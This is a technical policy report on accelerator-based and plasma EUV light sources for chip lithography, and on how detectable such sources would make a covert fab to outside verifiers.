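The compact design needs much less laser power than the 2024 version, mainly because its laser has a wavelength of 270 nanometres instead of about 500. In Deng and colleagues' formula, halving the laser wavelength cuts the required power about fivefold. The drawback is that high-power laser equipment is most mature in the infrared, around 1,030 nanometres.

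The 2022 goal was more than 1 kilowatt *per tool*, with several scanners drawing light from the same ring. One ring that met this goal could supply the large reference fab. A ring that gave 1 kilowatt in total would supply more than ten times what the small fab needs, but the large fab would need two. These figures don't account for light lost on the mirrors between the ring and the scanners.

An accelerator would also avoid the debris that tin plasma sheds onto the nearest mirror, because it makes light from a beam of electrons in a vacuum. The light has a narrow range of wavelengths, so the scanner's mirrors can use nearly all of it. But laser-like light interferes with itself and can leave a speckled exposure, which the optics would have to smooth out.

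### What the experiments have shown

Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao proposed SSMB at Stanford University in 2010. Their paper was theoretical, and Tsinghua University's *Microbunching illuminates new technological horizon* quotes Chao as saying that "nothing happened for five years". This was partly because few existing rings were suitable for testing the idea. Chao began promoting it in talks in 2015, researchers from Tsinghua and the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin joined the effort in 2016, and Tsinghua set up a task force in 2017.

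The team chose the Metrology Light Source, a 48-metre ring that belongs to Germany's national metrology institute. It can run in a mode where all electrons take almost the same time to complete a turn, whatever their energy. In most rings, differences in turn time would smear out a pattern as fine as a laser wavelength. The team lowered the electron energy from the usual 629 MeV to 250 MeV and the charge per bunch from 400 picocoulombs to less than 1.

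In the experiment published in *Nature* in 2021, the team fired a single laser pulse with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres at the electrons. One turn later, the electrons had formed microbunches and emitted coherent light at the laser's wavelength. The team could rule out ordinary radiation because the power rose with the square of the charge, as it should when electrons radiate in step, and the light covered only a narrow band of wavelengths.

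The experiment confirmed that electrons can keep a pattern finer than a micrometre while travelling 48 metres through magnets. It did not show that a ring can maintain such a pattern, because the laser acted on each bunch only once. The light was also infrared, with a wavelength almost 80 times that of EUV, and the bunches carried very little charge.

*Steady state microbunching high power light source* (Pan, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a bunch kept emitting coherent light for several turns after one laser pulse, in close agreement with theory. This means the microbunches lasted for several turns without another pulse. A working source has to renew them on every turn, and the team needed a different laser to do that.

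The second phase of the experiment began in 2025 with a laser that fires 6.25 million times a second, once for each turn of the electron beam. Its peak power is 20 kilowatts, a thousand times less than the earlier laser's, so each pulse changes the electrons' energy about 30 times less. Kruschinski, Grossman and colleagues presented the first results in May 2026 in *Quasi-Steady-State Microbunching from Multi-Turn Laser Modulation at the Metrology Light Source*. They could not measure the electrons' light while the laser was running, so they fired a chosen number of pulses, stopped the laser, and recorded the light on the following turns.

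The coherent light was very weak after one pulse and strongest after three. It dipped at around five and rose again at around eight. Simulations predict a similar pattern, because the laser makes electrons swing back and forth within each microbunch. Coherent light was still present after as many as 1,000 pulses. Kruschinski and colleagues say this may mean the microbunches had reached an almost steady state.

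The results matched theory only roughly. To move the peak from nine pulses to two, the team had to change the ring's settings about five times as much as the simulation predicted. The light also stayed stronger than expected after many pulses. Kruschinski and colleagues suspect effects their simplified model leaves out, and they could not rule out a gradual drift in timing between the laser and the electrons. They have yet to show clearly that the laser holds electrons inside individual microbunches, which is the main goal of this phase.

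A thousand turns of the Berlin ring take 0.16 milliseconds. A source for a fab would have to maintain microbunches with far more charge for hours, at about seven billion turns an hour. The number of turns matters less if the beam settles into a steady state, but 1,000 turns are too few to reveal effects that degrade a beam slowly.

### From infrared to EUV

The microbunches in Berlin are about a micrometre long, roughly 300 times longer than the 3 nanometres in the 2022 design. The Tsinghua group has used theory and simulation to try several ways to reach the shorter length.

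The simplest method, longitudinal weak focusing, uses one laser to hold the microbunches together. It cannot make them shorter than 50 to 100 nanometres, a length that suits infrared light. Longitudinal strong focusing squeezes them to a few nanometres but needs about a gigawatt of laser power, roughly a thousand times the most anyone has stored between mirrors. A laser that strong could run only in short bursts, so the average EUV power would be low.

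Generalised longitudinal strong focusing gets around the laser problem by using the beam's flat shape. The beam in a flat ring is extremely thin from top to bottom, and magnets can trade some of that thinness for shorter bunches. The 2023 and 2024 designs in the table use this approach, and in 2024 the group considered it the most promising of the three. But the electrons in such a thin beam scatter off one another, and the link between their vertical and lengthwise motion is hard to control. *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2026) says both problems remain difficult and proposes a fourth scheme.

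In the new scheme, one laser keeps the beam in loose microbunches about 250 nanometres long. Shortly before the radiator, magnets stretch each microbunch, a second laser imprints energy changes on it, and more magnets convert those changes into fine density ripples. The ripples contain a component with a spacing of 13.5 nanometres, one seventy-sixth of the laser's wavelength. After the radiator, a matching set of magnets and a third laser undo the changes. The group calculates that a 600 MeV ring of this kind would produce 1 kilowatt of EUV from an average current of half an ampere.

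Because the bunching factor is only about 0.1, the design increases the power by packing all the electrons into 1 per cent of the ring, which raises the current there to 50 amperes. Coherent power grows with the square of the current, so this gives 100 times as much light on average as spreading the same electrons evenly. A denser beam also disturbs itself more, so the design includes 52 metres of wigglers, strong magnets that make the electrons radiate, which damps their random motion. The wigglers give off 97 kilowatts of radiation, nearly a hundred times the EUV output.

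#### Laser power

The laser is closer than the electron beam to meeting the ring's requirements. Each laser beam bounces between mirrors in an optical enhancement cavity, which builds up high power from a weak input. In the 2026 design, about 100 watts of input maintain 1 megawatt inside the cavity. Tsinghua's own test cavity held a few tens of kilowatts in 2022. *Stochastic Cooling Enhanced Steady-State Microbunching* (Deng, 2025) cites a cavity that held 710 kilowatts stably, and the record is about 1 megawatt. In a working ring, the cavity would have to maintain that power while half an ampere of electrons passes between its mirrors.

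#### Beam stability

Undoing the laser's changes requires extreme precision. If an electron shifts slightly relative to the laser wave between the two lasers, the second one no longer cancels the first, and the error adds to the spread of energies in the beam. Deng gives a limit for the typical shift:

largest tolerable shift ≈ (λ / π) × √(2 / n)

Here λ is the wavelength of the emitted light and n is the number of turns the ring takes to damp a disturbance. The wigglers in the 2026 design take about 0.19 MeV from each electron per turn, so damping takes around 3,100 turns. For 13.5-nanometre light, the limit is then 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom.

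Deng and colleagues acknowledge that perfect cancellation is impossible in practice and list the timing between the lasers and the electrons as a critical issue. They also say that the behaviour of such a dense beam needs further study before they can justify the current they assume. The kilowatt is therefore a target whose assumptions still need testing, including in theory.

A lower figure may be more realistic for now. *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tsinghua ring that would give 350 watts, and says that its parameters are all consistent with one another for the first time. That suggests the earlier kilowatt designs had not achieved this. The conference listing shows a request to withdraw the poster and no plan for a paper, so outsiders can do little to check the details. If the figure is right, one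 such ring would still give the small reference fab several times the light it needs, while the large fab would need four or five rings.

### Has anyone decided to build one?

In 2021 Chuanxiang Tang, who leads the work at Tsinghua, hoped to build a dedicated ring in Beijing within five to six years if the group got funding, but a year later it was still looking for money. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology*, the *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2023 that China was planning a large lithography plant based on SSMB in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing.

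A photograph that supposedly showed the plant spread online. It showed the High Energy Photon Source, a large research ring under construction in Beijing's Huairou district, as the ring's design institute explained in Yicai Global's *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine*. The photograph is therefore not evidence of the plant, but officials may still have considered one in Xiong'an.

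The group's publications from May and July 2026 present designs but do not announce a decision to build. This doesn't rule out a secret project, which would not be announced. But many of the physicists who would have to design a secret ring are still publishing on basic problems they would need to solve first, so such a ring is unlikely to be far ahead of the published work.

### Shanghai's ring with a bypass

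A second Chinese group, based at Zhangjiang Laboratory and several other institutes in Shanghai, wants to avoid keeping microbunches in the ring. Its scheme, angular dispersion-induced microbunching, stores ordinary bunches in the ring and sends them into a side line, the bypass. There, a laser and magnets create microbunches, which emit EUV and then dissolve. The process thickens the beam vertically, so the beam returns to the ring, which damps it until it is thin enough for another pass. A linear accelerator replaces lost electrons.

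*Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.4 GeV ring with 12 superconducting wigglers, each 1.9 metres long with a peak field of 6.3 tesla. In simulations, the ring produces several hundred watts of EUV. An earlier version had a beam energy of 1 GeV and 18 wigglers. The group describes the new version as a step towards a technical design.

The ring's size can be roughly estimated from how fast it damps the beam. Each electron loses about 1.15 MeV per turn in magnets of this strength. Damping therefore takes around 2,400 turns (twice the electron's energy divided by the loss per turn), which the design has to complete in 1.46 milliseconds. Each turn then lasts 0.6 microseconds, so the ring is about 180 metres around. That is similar to Tsinghua's, but the Shanghai machine also needs the bypass and a linear accelerator that can bring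 electrons to the full 1.4 GeV.

Shanghai's approach is easier in one respect, because the microbunches have to last for only a single pass. But the machine has to continually move a dense beam out of the ring and back without losing much of it, and it needs a dozen powerful superconducting magnets. One machine would give the small reference fab plenty of light, but the large fab would need several.

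### Free-electron lasers in Japan and the United States

KEK, Japan's national accelerator laboratory, has designed a free-electron laser to supply a group of scanners. A superconducting linear accelerator would accelerate electrons to about 800 MeV and send them once through a long undulator. The installation would be roughly 200 metres long and 20 metres wide, and would produce about 10 kilowatts of EUV from a current of 10 milliamperes.

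An electron beam of 10 milliamperes at 800 MeV carries 8 megawatts, and only about a thousandth of that would leave as EUV. Discarding the rest would waste power and make the spent beam a serious radiation hazard. KEK's design, an energy-recovery linac, therefore sends the electrons back through the accelerator half a radio-frequency cycle out of step, so that they slow down and return their energy to the field, which then accelerates the next electrons. KEK has a small energy-recovery linac for testing, but the EUV version is still only a design.

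In June 2026 the US government finalised a $150 million award for xLight, an American company founded in 2021, to build and demonstrate a prototype free-electron laser, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The prototype will be in Albany, New York. xLight plans to place its lasers outside the fab and distribute the light to several scanners at once, according to Converge Digest. Press reports put the size of a commercial installation at about 100 by 50 metres.

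The award makes xLight the only one of these four projects with public money committed to building an EUV source. A successful prototype would also matter for China's prospects, because it would show that scanners can work with light from an accelerator, which is an open question for the rings in Beijing and Shanghai too. It would provide little evidence about SSMB itself, since a free-electron laser does not need to preserve microbunches from one turn to the next.

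KEK's 10 kilowatts would be enough for about six large reference fabs, while the small fab would use less than 1 per cent of it. A smaller fab could save electricity by running the accelerator at a lower current, but it could not shrink the machine in proportion, because the wavelength depends on the energy of the electrons. Making 13.5-nanometre light with any practical undulator takes electrons of hundreds of MeV, whether the fab needs 20 watts or 10,000.

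## What an accelerator light source would add to a fab's visibility

An accelerator needs a hall, electricity, cooling, concrete to contain its radiation, and specialists to build and run it. A conventional fab already has most of these on a large scale, so the accelerator's effect on visibility depends on how much it adds and whether any of it is unusual enough to recognise from outside.

### The hall

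*Recent progress on a Steady-State MicroBunching light source at Tsinghua University* (Li, 2022) gives the circumference of the university's planned 400 MeV ring as 138.43 metres. A circle of that length is 44 metres across. The design also includes a linear accelerator to bring the electrons up to energy, and a "stretcher" ring, where short pulses of electrons circulate about 200 times until they spread into a continuous beam. With shielding, power supplies and cooling equipment, the installation would probably fill 3,000 to 5,000 square metres.

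The accelerator would take up about as much floor as the small reference fab's cleanroom, and 10 to 25 per cent of that fab's whole site. The large fab would occupy about 13 hectares if it had Micron's proportions, so the accelerator would take up only 2 to 4 per cent of that area.

The Shanghai design by Lu and colleagues is bigger, with a ring 172.8 metres around, plus the bypass and a linear accelerator that brings electrons to the full 1.4 GeV. Copper accelerators typically add about 20 MeV per metre, so the linear accelerator alone would be at least 70 metres long.

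KEK's free-electron laser, at 200 by 20 metres, covers about the same area as Tsinghua's installation but has a much more awkward shape. Factory buildings 200 metres long are common, though few are so narrow, and a wider building could contain the machine along with other things. KEK has said a fab would need a much smaller version, and has proposed shortening the accelerator by sending the electrons through it twice. In drawings by xLight, the American company building a prototype in Albany, the accelerator sits in an underground vault and the light enters the fab through the sub-fab, the service floor beneath the cleanroom.

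These machines would therefore not stand out by size beside a large fab, and all of them would fit in or under an ordinary industrial building. They would be easiest to detect by satellite during construction. A tunnel for a ring 138 metres in circumference, with walls and roof a metre thick, takes roughly 1,500 cubic metres of concrete, or about 190 lorry loads, which is little for a fab site. But a commercial satellite could easily make out the tunnel's curved wall, 44 metres across, though only before the tunnel was covered.

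### How much electricity a ring uses

Electrons radiate whenever a magnet bends their path, and the ring has to replace the energy they lose:

energy loss per turn (keV) = 88.5 × E⁴ / ρ

E is the electron energy in GeV and ρ is the bending radius in metres. Multiplying the loss per turn in keV by the current in amperes gives the radiated power in kilowatts. At 400 MeV, E⁴ is 0.0256, so with a bending radius of 1 metre, each electron loses 2.3 keV per turn. A 1-ampere beam therefore radiates 2.3 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle uses. In the compact 800 MeV ring that Deng and colleagues described in 2023, each electron would lose 18 keV per turn, so a 1.5-ampere beam would radiate 27 kilowatts.

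Most of the beam's energy loss occurs in the wigglers, the strong magnets that damp the beam. For a 600 MeV ring, Deng and colleagues calculate that each electron loses 7.7 keV per turn in the bends and 328 keV in the wigglers. Including the EUV emission, the beam loses 68 kilowatts at an average current of 0.2 amperes. The radio-frequency cavities that replace this energy lose another 49 kilowatts in their walls. Deng and colleagues estimate that the whole radio-frequency system needs 100 to 200 kilowatts. Magnets, vacuum pumps and cooling bring the total to several hundred kilowatts, for 1 kilowatt of EUV. The lasers add little, because each optical cavity needs only about 100 watts of input.

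Each electron in Shanghai's ring loses 1.1 MeV per turn, nearly all of it in the superconducting wigglers. At the design current of 1 ampere, the beam therefore radiates 1.1 megawatts, more than 15 times as much as Tsinghua's, but produces less EUV.

Designers tend to underestimate how much power the equipment around the beam uses, so a working ring is a useful check on their estimates. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) reports that its 2.4 GeV research ring, the Swiss Light Source, accounted for 19 per cent of the institute's electricity use, which ranged from 114 to 130 gigawatt-hours a year between 2015 and 2020. The ring therefore drew an average of 2.5 to 2.8 megawatts. PSI's figures for the ring's radio-frequency system, which turned 44 per cent of its grid power into radio waves, imply that only about 0.25 megawatts reached the beam.

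Tsinghua's ring would draw 0.7 megawatts if it also used ten times as much power as its beam, and nearly 2 megawatts if its magnets, cooling and laboratories used almost as much as those of the larger Swiss ring. A fair range is 0.5 to 2 megawatts. By the same reasoning, Shanghai's ring would draw 3 to 5 megawatts, since supplying its beam at 44 to 56 per cent efficiency alone takes at least 2 megawatts.

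Operators can also reduce a ring's power consumption. A recent rebuild of the Swiss ring cut its consumption by 425 kilowatts by using permanent magnets, which need no current. Adlershof reports that operators of the much smaller ring in Berlin lowered the power of its radio transmitter without degrading the light.

### Linacs and their helium plants

A superconducting linear accelerator (linac) uses more electricity for refrigeration than for anything else. *EUV-FEL Light Source for Future Lithography* (Nakamura, Kato and colleagues at KEK, 2023) puts the total power demand at 7 megawatts for 10 kilowatts of EUV. Refrigeration takes 3.2 megawatts of this, the radio-frequency source 1.3, other components 1.0 and the building's infrastructure 1.5.

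The refrigerators use liquid helium to keep the accelerating cavities about two degrees above absolute zero. They use almost as much power when the machine makes little light, because most of the heat comes from the accelerating field in the cavities and doesn't depend on the beam current. A fab that needed only 80 watts of EUV could reduce the radio-frequency power but little else, so it would still use 5 to 6 megawatts. It could not easily switch to copper cavities, which need no helium, because 80 watts would take nearly a million pulses a second at the pulse energy KEK has simulated, and copper accelerators of this kind usually produce about a hundred.

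KEK notes that the heat in a cavity grows with the square of the accelerating field. A shorter linac therefore needs more refrigeration. Halving the field doubles the length the accelerator needs but cuts the heat per metre to a quarter, so refrigeration falls by half.

The helium plant is also the most recognisable part of the installation. It needs large compressors, an insulated "cold box", and usually a row of long outdoor tanks to hold the helium when the machine warms up. These tanks would look out of place beside a warehouse but much less so in a fab's gas yard, since fabs already store plenty of gas and buy helium to cool wafers during etching.

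Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a plasma source uses 1.1 megawatts to produce 250 watts of EUV, or 4.4 megawatts per kilowatt of EUV. That estimate is out of date, because ASML's current scanner uses about 1.2 megawatts in total with a 600-watt source, so the source uses at most 2 megawatts per kilowatt. Bits&Chips reports that an American project is investigating a drive laser that might make plasma sources ten times more efficient. For now, both the Tsinghua ring and the KEK linac would use less electricity than plasma sources of equal output, if they worked as designed and ran at full power.

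| Electricity for the light source, megawatts | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma sources, 250 watts each | 1.1 | 5–8 |
| Tsinghua ring, 1 kilowatt of EUV | 0.5–2 (one ring) | 1–4 (two rings) |
| Shanghai ring, several hundred watts | 3–5 (one ring) | 9–25 (three to five rings) |
| KEK linac, 10 kilowatts | 5–6 | 6–7 |
| *Whole fab, for comparison* | *10–30* | *100–200* |

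At the large fab, only the Shanghai design would change electricity use enough for an outsider to notice, and only if the outsider knew that use to within 10 or 20 per cent. At the small fab, a linac could account for from a sixth to more than half of the power. But an analyst would see only a small factory that uses a lot of electricity, and a small fab with a plasma source would look the same.

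### Radiation and radio waves

Storage rings release very little stray radiation, so an accelerator would be hard to find that way. At 1 ampere, the electrons in Tsinghua's 400 MeV ring carry about 180 joules in total, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight 18 metres. The beam in Shanghai's ring carries about 800 joules, and Lu and colleagues calculate that it would last a little over an hour without topping up. The electrons that escape and hit the walls therefore deposit about 0.2 watts.

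Electrons of this energy knock neutrons out of the metal they hit, at a rate of roughly a trillion per second for each kilowatt, so 0.2 watts produces 200 million per second. A metre of concrete stops all but a few in a thousand. Twenty metres from the ring, the neutrons that get through would about equal the natural background from cosmic rays. At 60 metres they would raise the background by a tenth, no more than a change in the weather does. A detector outside the fence of even a small fab would probably register nothing unusual.

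The wigglers' radiation is no easier to measure. With a 600 MeV beam and a 4 tesla field, they emit mostly soft X-rays of around 1 keV, which cannot penetrate the metal wall of the vacuum chamber.

Shanghai's bypass could raise the losses. If each bunch went through it every 5 milliseconds, the beam power in the line would be about 160 kilowatts, and losing one electron in 10,000 would deposit 16 watts. That is 80 times the earlier figure, but adding less than a metre of concrete to the shielding would offset the increase.

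In KEK's linac, energy recovery slows the electrons to about 11 MeV before they reach the beam dump, the block that absorbs them. At 10 milliamperes they still deliver about 110 kilowatts, but 11 MeV is close to the minimum energy for knocking neutrons out of most metals. In *ERL-based High-power FEL Source for EUV Lithography*, Nakamura therefore expects much less activation, the process by which radiation makes surrounding material radioactive, than in an ordinary linac. An inspector inside the building could measure activated metal with a hand-held detector at a distance of a metre or less, but the metal would be undetectable from outside. Some of the isotopes last for years, so an inspector could find evidence of an accelerator even after its owners had switched it off.

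Radio waves might be detectable from further away. Lu and colleagues' cavities run at 499.66 megahertz, and Tsinghua's injector uses 50-megawatt bursts, according to Deng's 2022 progress talk, *清华大学“稳态微聚束”加速器光源研究进展*. Metal pipes and cavities confine nearly all of this power. If a thousandth of a watt leaked out as a steady tone, a good receiver a kilometre away could pick it up in open country, even if the building's walls weakened it ten-thousandfold. In a city, the receiver would have to separate it from television broadcasts in the same band. The injector's pulses, at 2,856 megahertz, resemble those of the small linacs that hospitals use for radiotherapy.

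Someone with a radio receiver near the site and a reason to suspect an accelerator might confirm one by its radio leakage. A satellite hundreds of kilometres up almost certainly could not, and a metal-lined hall would block the signal from reaching even a nearby receiver.

### One source for a whole fab

EUV cannot travel through air or optical fibre, so it has to go through vacuum pipes, steered by mirrors at shallow angles. If five mirrors stand between the accelerator and a scanner and each reflects 90 per cent of the light, 59 per cent arrives. The large fab would then need three 1-kilowatt rings instead of two. Every extra bend loses more light, and the pipes have to stay aligned over their whole length. The accelerator and the scanners therefore belong on the same site, probably within about a hundred metres of each other.

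A shared accelerator helps a verifier, because whoever finds it has also found the lithography. It also departs from the usual fab layout, in which each machine has its own support equipment. According to the American Physical Society's *2024 Newsletter*, fabs want that equipment directly below the machine and within its footprint, so that they can pack machines closely and rearrange them. Space and cost were among the reasons chipmakers long dismissed the idea of a shared accelerator.

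Sharing one light source among scanners becomes more appealing as a fab gets larger. *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (2022), a review of the technology, predicts that one machine will supply a whole factory. In *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab*, xLight promises that one laser will supply up to 12 scanners, and compares it to the central plant that supplies a fab's other utilities. Twelve current scanners would be enough for about three large reference fabs.

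If the single source fails, every scanner stops. Research rings typically provide light to users for about 5,000 hours a year and spend much of the rest on maintenance and upgrades, while a commercial fab runs all 8,760 hours. The large fab's operator would therefore want a spare accelerator, which would require a second hall and a second set of specialised parts. The small fab could do without a spare. It needs its only scanner at most a quarter of the time, so it could stop for weeks of repairs and catch up later.

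By Nakamura and colleagues' estimates, a linac would make no economic sense for a small fab. KEK's machine would cost about $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run. A 250-watt plasma source costs $20 million, plus $15 million a year to run, mainly because tin keeps spoiling its collector mirror. The large fab would need five to seven plasma sources, so a linac would recover its extra cost in four to nine years. The small fab would pay 20 times as much for a linac as for a plasma source, pay more every year to run it, and use less than 1 per cent of its light. A government that could not make a plasma source might accept that, but the accelerator would then be bigger and more expensive than the fab's output seems to justify.

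### What the builders would have to buy

A ring consists mostly of magnets, vacuum pumps and power supplies that any research ring also needs. Deng's 2022 talk lists the parts that SSMB adds: an optical cavity that stores very high laser power, an injector that delivers long pulses at about 1 ampere, and induction cells, which use pulsed magnetic fields to replace the energy the electrons lose. The group had built a prototype induction cell that produced 1 kilovolt a million times a second.

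A ring that loses 341 keV per turn would need 341 such cells, so Deng and colleagues later switched to ordinary radio-frequency cavities, which are less distinctive, and the 2026 design keeps them. But the damping that causes the loss requires about 20 superconducting wigglers, each 2 metres long, and Shanghai's ring needs 12. A research ring usually has one or two, so an order for a dozen or more would stand out to anyone who learned of it. The mirrors for the optical cavity are also rare, since they must absorb only a few millionths of the light that hits them.

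A linac requires niobium cavities and a large helium refrigerator. Two European companies, Linde and Air Liquide, have long dominated the market for such refrigerators, though Chinese firms now make them too. China's makers of niobium cavities supply SHINE, an X-ray laser in Shanghai with a planned energy of 8 GeV. An 800 MeV machine would need about a tenth as many cavities, so the order might look like spare parts or an upgrade.

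Foreign suppliers could report unusual orders, as they could for a conventional fab. If Chinese institutes and companies supplied everything, a foreign government would need an informant inside one of them. Very few buyers would want twelve wigglers, so an informant at a wiggler supplier would be more valuable than one at a company that sells vacuum pumps.

### The people who could build one

The specialists are few, and so far they have worked in the open. Li reports that Tsinghua's project began in 2017 with colleagues from Germany, France, the United States, South Korea and elsewhere, and an online workshop in December 2020 drew more than 80 people from 20 institutes. In *Progress of Tsinghua SSMB EUV Light Source Development*, Deng (2021) thanks the Berlin experiment's 13 members by name, eight of them from German institutes. A Tsinghua departmental newsletter publicly presented the work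 as a possible answer to the hardest problem in making lithography machines in China.

The funding can also be traced through public sources. In a talk in August 2022, Deng announced that the group would apply to a state programme for research on large scientific facilities. The group acknowledged a 2022 grant from China's National Key Research and Development Program in its papers from 2023 and 2024.

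A verifier could learn a lot with little effort by watching such a community. If a dozen of its members stopped publishing, stopped attending conferences or moved to an unfamiliar employer, colleagues abroad would notice. The evidence would be ambiguous, because people also retire, go into industry or lose their funding. The request to withdraw Tsinghua's poster on a 350-watt ring in 2026, for example, could reflect secrecy or a mistake in the calculations.

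Companies are also less open than universities, even when they have nothing illicit to hide. At the main accelerator conference in May 2026, Nguyen (2026) of xLight presented simulations of a laser for several scanners, and according to the conference listing, no paper is expected to follow. If a Chinese company took over the work from Tsinghua, publications might stop for purely commercial reasons.

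Running the source would add perhaps a few dozen people to the fab's staff, too few to notice in a headcount. But operators of a high-current ring are hard to recruit, and in China most of them would come from a handful of institutes.

### Civilian light sources as cover

Almost everything a lithography source would need could be explained as equipment for one of China's many research accelerators. The Hefei Light Source, an 800 MeV ring 66 metres around, has been running for decades and has the same energy as Tsinghua's compact design. SHINE's superconducting linac needs cavities and helium, as KEK's does. Some civilian research even has the same application. *High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* (2026) explores producing light at wavelengths shorter than EUV, which future scanners might use.

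A declared research ring might hide a fab better than a secret ring would. The facility Li described would have three beamlines for EUV and lithography research, and a single scanner on one of them could meet the small reference fab's needs. Visitors would expect to see a scanner there, but not the 150 machines for etching, deposition and inspection that the fab would also need. These would have to be close by, because every wafer returns to the scanner about 20 times. Even finding them alongside the scanner would not prove that the site was a covert fab, because some institutes run pilot lines for chips.

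#### The "lithography factory" in Xiong'an

People have already confused the two kinds of facility. In September 2023, soon after Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, articles and videos about SSMB spread across the Chinese internet. According to Asia Times, they called the accelerator the "lithographic cannon" and predicted it would free China from export controls. One writer wrote that Tsinghua was proposing a huge factory rather than a machine, and that China had plenty of land and workers.

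The story had a real basis. Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* (*China plans to build a giant chip factory driven by particle accelerator*) that the Tsinghua team was discussing a site with the authorities in Xiong'an. The plan was to put several lithography machines around one accelerator with a circumference of 100 to 150 metres. Asia Times traced the talks to a forum on 23 February 2023, where Zhilong Pan of Tsinghua looked for a location with officials and academics from Hebei province.

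The ring's design institute told Yicai Global that the photograph circulated as proof showed the High Energy Photon Source in Huairou. An interested party's denial is weak evidence, but public records support this one. *HEPS in the media*, from IHEP, the institute that built the Huairou ring, gives its circumference as 1,360.4 metres, about ten times that of the ring in the Xiong'an plan. Huairou Science City's *High Energy Photon Source (HEPS)* (2024) gives a site of 976 mu, or 65 hectares, with 124,780 square metres of buildings. Xiong'an is some 150 kilometres from Huairou, on the other side of Beijing.

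A science writer in Caixin's *China's Chipmaking Breakthrough Too Good to Be True* (2023) added that the technology was still at the proof-of-concept stage and at least 15 to 20 years from practical use. The Berlin results since then give no strong reason to think this estimate was far too pessimistic.

Analysts could clear up the mistake within days because the civilian ring was so well documented. Mistaking a lithography plant for a research ring would be harder to correct, since the plant's owners would have no interest in correcting it. The best evidence for a plan in Xiong'an was a report of a meeting. Satellite images could not have revealed the plan because there was nothing yet to photograph.

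#### How good the cover is

Research accelerators are rare, which weakens this cover. China has perhaps one or two dozen rings and free-electron lasers of the relevant energy, including those under construction. Their institutes publish the parameters, list the beamlines and invite outside scientists to use them. A verifier could keep a complete register, send visitors to each site and ask about any accelerator missing from the register. If a hidden fab existed among only 20 look-alikes, a flagged site would be the fab about four times in five, given the error rates assumed in the earlier example.

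That calculation applies only to evidence that identifies an accelerator, such as a tunnel under construction, an order for wigglers, a radio tone or a physicist's account. The Huairou ring is easy to spot because its building is ring-shaped. But a flat-roofed building with a 44-metre ring inside looks like any other hall, so an observer with only a picture of the roof would have to pick it out from thousands of factories and warehouses.

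NIST says xLight plans to start using its Albany prototype with current EUV scanners in 2028. Analysts should then have their first chance to measure the power draw, radio leakage and staffing of an accelerator that supplies light for lithography, rather than relying on drawings.

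## Chinese plasma light sources and how well their development was hidden

Every EUV scanner that makes chips today gets its light from hot tin plasma. ASML and some Chinese groups heat the tin with lasers alone (LPP), while other Chinese groups use an electric discharge (LDP). A plasma source sits close to the one scanner it serves, so the fab needs no accelerator tunnel, thick shielding or helium plant. Chinese engineers have built a complete EUV machine in secret, and how it became known gives some idea of how long a lithography programme can stay hidden.

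### How a laser makes EUV from tin

In an ASML machine, the light is produced in four steps:

1. A nozzle fires droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, so that the next pulse hits more of the tin at once.
3. A strong pulse from a carbon dioxide laser heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The atoms lose roughly 8 to 14 of their electrons, and the resulting ions emit strongly around 13.5 nanometres.
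4. The collector, a bowl-shaped mirror with dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, gathers the light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner.

The hard part is doing this tens of thousands of times a second. *Characteristics of laser induced discharge tin plasma and its extreme ultraviolet radiation* describes the technique as complicated because the droplet and both laser pulses have to coincide in time and space. ASML's strongest production source gives 600 watts from 60,000 droplets a second, according to van Gerven (2026) in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. ASML's 1,000-watt demonstration uses 100,000 droplets a second and stronger laser pulses.

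Only a few per cent of the laser's energy becomes useful EUV. Much of the rest leaves as light of other wavelengths and as fast tin ions, which erode the collector mirror. Tin vapour also settles on the collector, and a film a few nanometres thick is enough to spoil it. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the ions and turns deposited tin into a gas that pumps can remove, but the collector still wears out. Raising the power requires more tin and speeds up the wear. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* (2026), a Chinese article on the supply chain for these sources, lists replacing the collector among the largest costs of running an EUV scanner.

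### How a discharge does it

An LDP source replaces the big laser with a bank of capacitors. In the design that European companies developed in the 2000s, two metal discs turn with their lower edges in baths of liquid tin, which coats them with a film. A small laser pulse vaporises a little tin from one disc. The vapour bridges the gap to the other disc, and the capacitors discharge through it. The current of thousands of amperes creates a magnetic field that squeezes the vapour into a thin column (a "Z-pinch") and heats it until it emits EUV.

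The discs block the light in many directions, so the source collects it with several nested curved mirrors instead of a bowl-shaped collector. The light strikes these mirrors at shallow angles. A trap of thin metal foils in front of the mirrors catches debris but also blocks some of the light.

The plasma is also larger than a laser-heated one. A scanner can use only light from a very small spot, so a larger plasma wastes more of its output. *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of plasma in experiments and simulations. The discharge plasma was hotter, but so large that the paper recommends further work on compressing it before using it to inspect masks, the plates whose patterns a scanner projects onto the wafer.

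The electrodes limit the power most, because they sit within about a centimetre of the plasma and lose some of their surface with each discharge. Rotating the discs and renewing the tin film spreads the damage but does not stop it. Jia, Zou and Hong at Tsinghua University are studying a source that drives the current through gas by induction, so it has no electrodes to wear out (*Research on the discharge characteristics of repetition-frequency electrodeless Z-pinch*, 2026). They classify the American design they build on as a medium-power source.

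### Why scanner makers gave up on discharges

Discharge sources were once ahead. In the mid-2000s, the German company XTREME technologies generated 400 watts of EUV in a tin discharge, of which it estimated a scanner could use 50. A rival source from Philips reached about the same usable power. The industry wanted 115 watts, which it expected to be enough for 120 wafers an hour because it assumed resists would be much more sensitive than those fabs use today.

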